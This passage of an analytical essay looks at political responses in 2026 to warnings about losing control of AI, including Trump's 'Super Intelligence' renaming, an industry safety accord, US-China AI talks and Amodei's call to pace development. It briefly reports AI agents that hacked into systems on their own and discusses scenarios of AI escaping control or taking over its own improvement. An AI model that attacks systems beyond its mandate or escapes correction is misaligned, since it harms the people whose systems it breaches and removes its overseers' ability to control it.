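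The share sale mixed warning and advertisement even more oddly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's leaked prospectus. In it, Anthropic sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares have to disclose risks, so the warning doesn't prove that anybody at Anthropic wanted to frighten investors. But if investors buy at that price after reading it, they will show that even an explicit warning about existential risk can leave the prize attractive.

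### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

When a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. This looks like what Samin feared, because Trump's reply addressed only the claim about power. But *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told the same reporters unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He had heard about the danger and didn't believe in it, so putting the claim about losing control first would probably not have helped.

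Superville and Tang also report him saying that winning would help to address the risks, which is the safety argument for racing in brief. The next day he wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The government may have that power, but this doesn't answer the claim about losing control of AI, because a chief executive threatened with prison may still be unable to correct the company's AI.

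Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason as Trump and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. WYSO also quotes David Sacks, by now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, who said he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories. He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should "go ahead" and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He didn't dispute that the models might be dangerous, but he treated the danger as each company's own problem.

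That works for a faulty car, because the manufacturer can withdraw it without making other manufacturers' cars more dangerous. It works less well if a rival is building the same thing and an accident would hurt everyone. Sacks also told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The word "enabled" suggests misuse by a criminal, although Amodei had just described agents that attacked on their own.

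*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies generally dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress remained divided. An advocate with no financial stake in AI can answer the charge of self-interest, but would still have to show that the warnings are not overblown.

Trump and Amodei also drew opposite conclusions from the American lead. Trump said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the lead over China was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, and that some people thought it was two. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. The delay he wants is about as long as the lead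 Trump claims, so it could use up the whole lead if China carried on at full speed. This is presumably one reason Amodei insists on chip controls.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader has more reason to pause only if the fear of losing control is strong enough, but Trump thinks that won't happen.

### A brand called Super Intelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published as a warning in 2014. In September 2026 Trump made the word the US government's name for AI, a change he proposed to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used the new term at the Security Council the next day. Altman and Amodei also briefed the council that day on AI, including its risks.

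On 29 September, Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". He explained that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, praises the technology's "limitless opportunities" and does not mention risk or loss of control. Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when a Quinnipiac University poll found 71% in favour of stricter guardrails and 73% opposed to a new data centre in their own community.

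For now, the new official US term, "superintelligence", covers exactly what US law already called artificial intelligence. It therefore includes existing systems such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which power America.gov, a website for federal services that may soon help people renew their passports.

This is awkward for campaigners who use the word "superintelligence". A civil servant who hears that nobody can control superintelligence may think of the passport website, and a call to ban it could sound like a call to ban all AI. The order gives Trump's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition based on the technology's capabilities. Congress might then have to choose between that definition and the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. Advocates who speak to federal officials may do better to avoid the word and talk about AI that its builders couldn't correct or switch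 off.

Trump's choice of name is a very clear case of someone taking up the power claim, but it doesn't show that a warning gave him the idea. The idea may have come from AI companies, which also use "superintelligence" for what they hope to build. He had shared meals and posed for photographs with the people who run them.

### The accord

The one-page accord commits companies to four layers of checks:

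- internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The companies also promise controls to keep their models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". This concedes part of the control claim, because it admits that a model might attack something without being told to. Their other promises assume that a company can prevent this if enough people check its work. If nobody could control a superintelligence, an honest auditor could only report that the controls had failed. The companies promise to fix such problems, but the accord doesn't explain what they should do if they can't. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no standard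 way of testing.

Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators, an agreement among companies in democracies to limit their pace, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The White House took up something like the first proposal, which would slow American companies least, but the accord sets no limit on pace. Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

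The attendees also disagreed about the accord they had signed or supported. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks congratulated the companies on "accepting responsibility" and gave Trump the credit. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign. The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

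At the signing, a ceremony about safety, Trump again described a contest with "a winner and a loser" and said that "you're probably not going to have a second place". He was beside executives who had publicly agreed to slow down, but he doesn't seem to have seen any contradiction, perhaps because he thinks the companies can handle safety while the country tries to win.

Landau-Taylor's prediction that the military would take over AI development remains untested. It applied only if activists first convinced the US government of the danger, and the government doesn't seem convinced, since it leaves AI to private companies.

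### One dialogue with two names

The American and Chinese governments announced the same talks under different names. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In *Urgent* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both accounts mention risks and benefits, a next round in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

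The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Chinese officials may simply have seen no reason to rename a whole field. But the reply is also consistent with China's AI+ Initiative, which leaves out superintelligence, and it allowed Beijing to discuss AI's dangers without accepting a name that makes AI sound like something to win.

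CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the threat, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control. Xi sounded more worried, but his full sentence begins, "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", so he was claiming that governments can control AI. A leader who believes this could build a superintelligence with a clear conscience. An authoritarian ruler would also want a superintelligence to be under human control, and Xi did not specify in this remark which humans he meant.

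China's state-run *Global Times* had already responded to Amodei. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper calling the proposed slowdown an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei had made this accusation easier by promising to preserve the American lead, though the newspaper might have said the same about any American proposal. The response is probably the best evidence from September that mixing warnings about loss of control with claims about strategic advantage does harm. A slowdown needs both governments to believe the warning, but the passages that might reassure an American official gave Chinese readers a reason to think it was a trick.

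The incident channel is a modest sign that both governments expect something to go wrong. It could help if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise suspect a deliberate attack. But it is far weaker than verification, which would require letting inspectors in to confirm that a country has slowed down. Trump seems unwilling to allow that. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and afterwards he ruled out sharing much with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

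### Wording or events

Amodei is one of the few speakers who explained why he changed his mind. He cites how fast AI had been improving since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident. As recently as January he had written, in a line Axios quoted, that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He had known the arguments for slowing down for years but thought they made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to behave coherently as agents. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

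Events seem to have mattered more to Amodei than anybody's choice of words, though the arguments may still have affected how he understood those events. He warns readers not to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, as someone who had never heard of misalignment might well have done. The accord's promise about hacking also follows the incidents closely, and Basu presents the whole document as Washington's response to them. Alberto gives some of the credit to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a warning in words that people listened to because of Coxon's job.

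But Trump knew about the same incidents and still said the danger wouldn't happen, so events don't persuade everyone either. Sobel's speech is the easiest to trace to a campaign, because ControlAI had drafted the bill he was introducing. But nobody can tell whether he would have been just as worried without the campaign, after a summer of news about agents breaking into companies.

Public statements are also an imperfect guide to what people believe. Trump was about to negotiate with Xi and had reason to exaggerate the American lead. Amodei was about to sell shares and may have wanted to seem both responsible and likely to win. Newspapers don't cover the officials who heard the control claim and quietly changed a budget or a plan. And Trump was responding to a man who proposed slowing down and wants to stay ahead of China, so his answer is weak evidence of how he would take the narrower message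 that no one, including the United States, could control what they built.

In November, Amodei gave his own view of that message in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. On this last point, he adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. He now wants laws that set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, as well as testing, audits and embedded evaluators.
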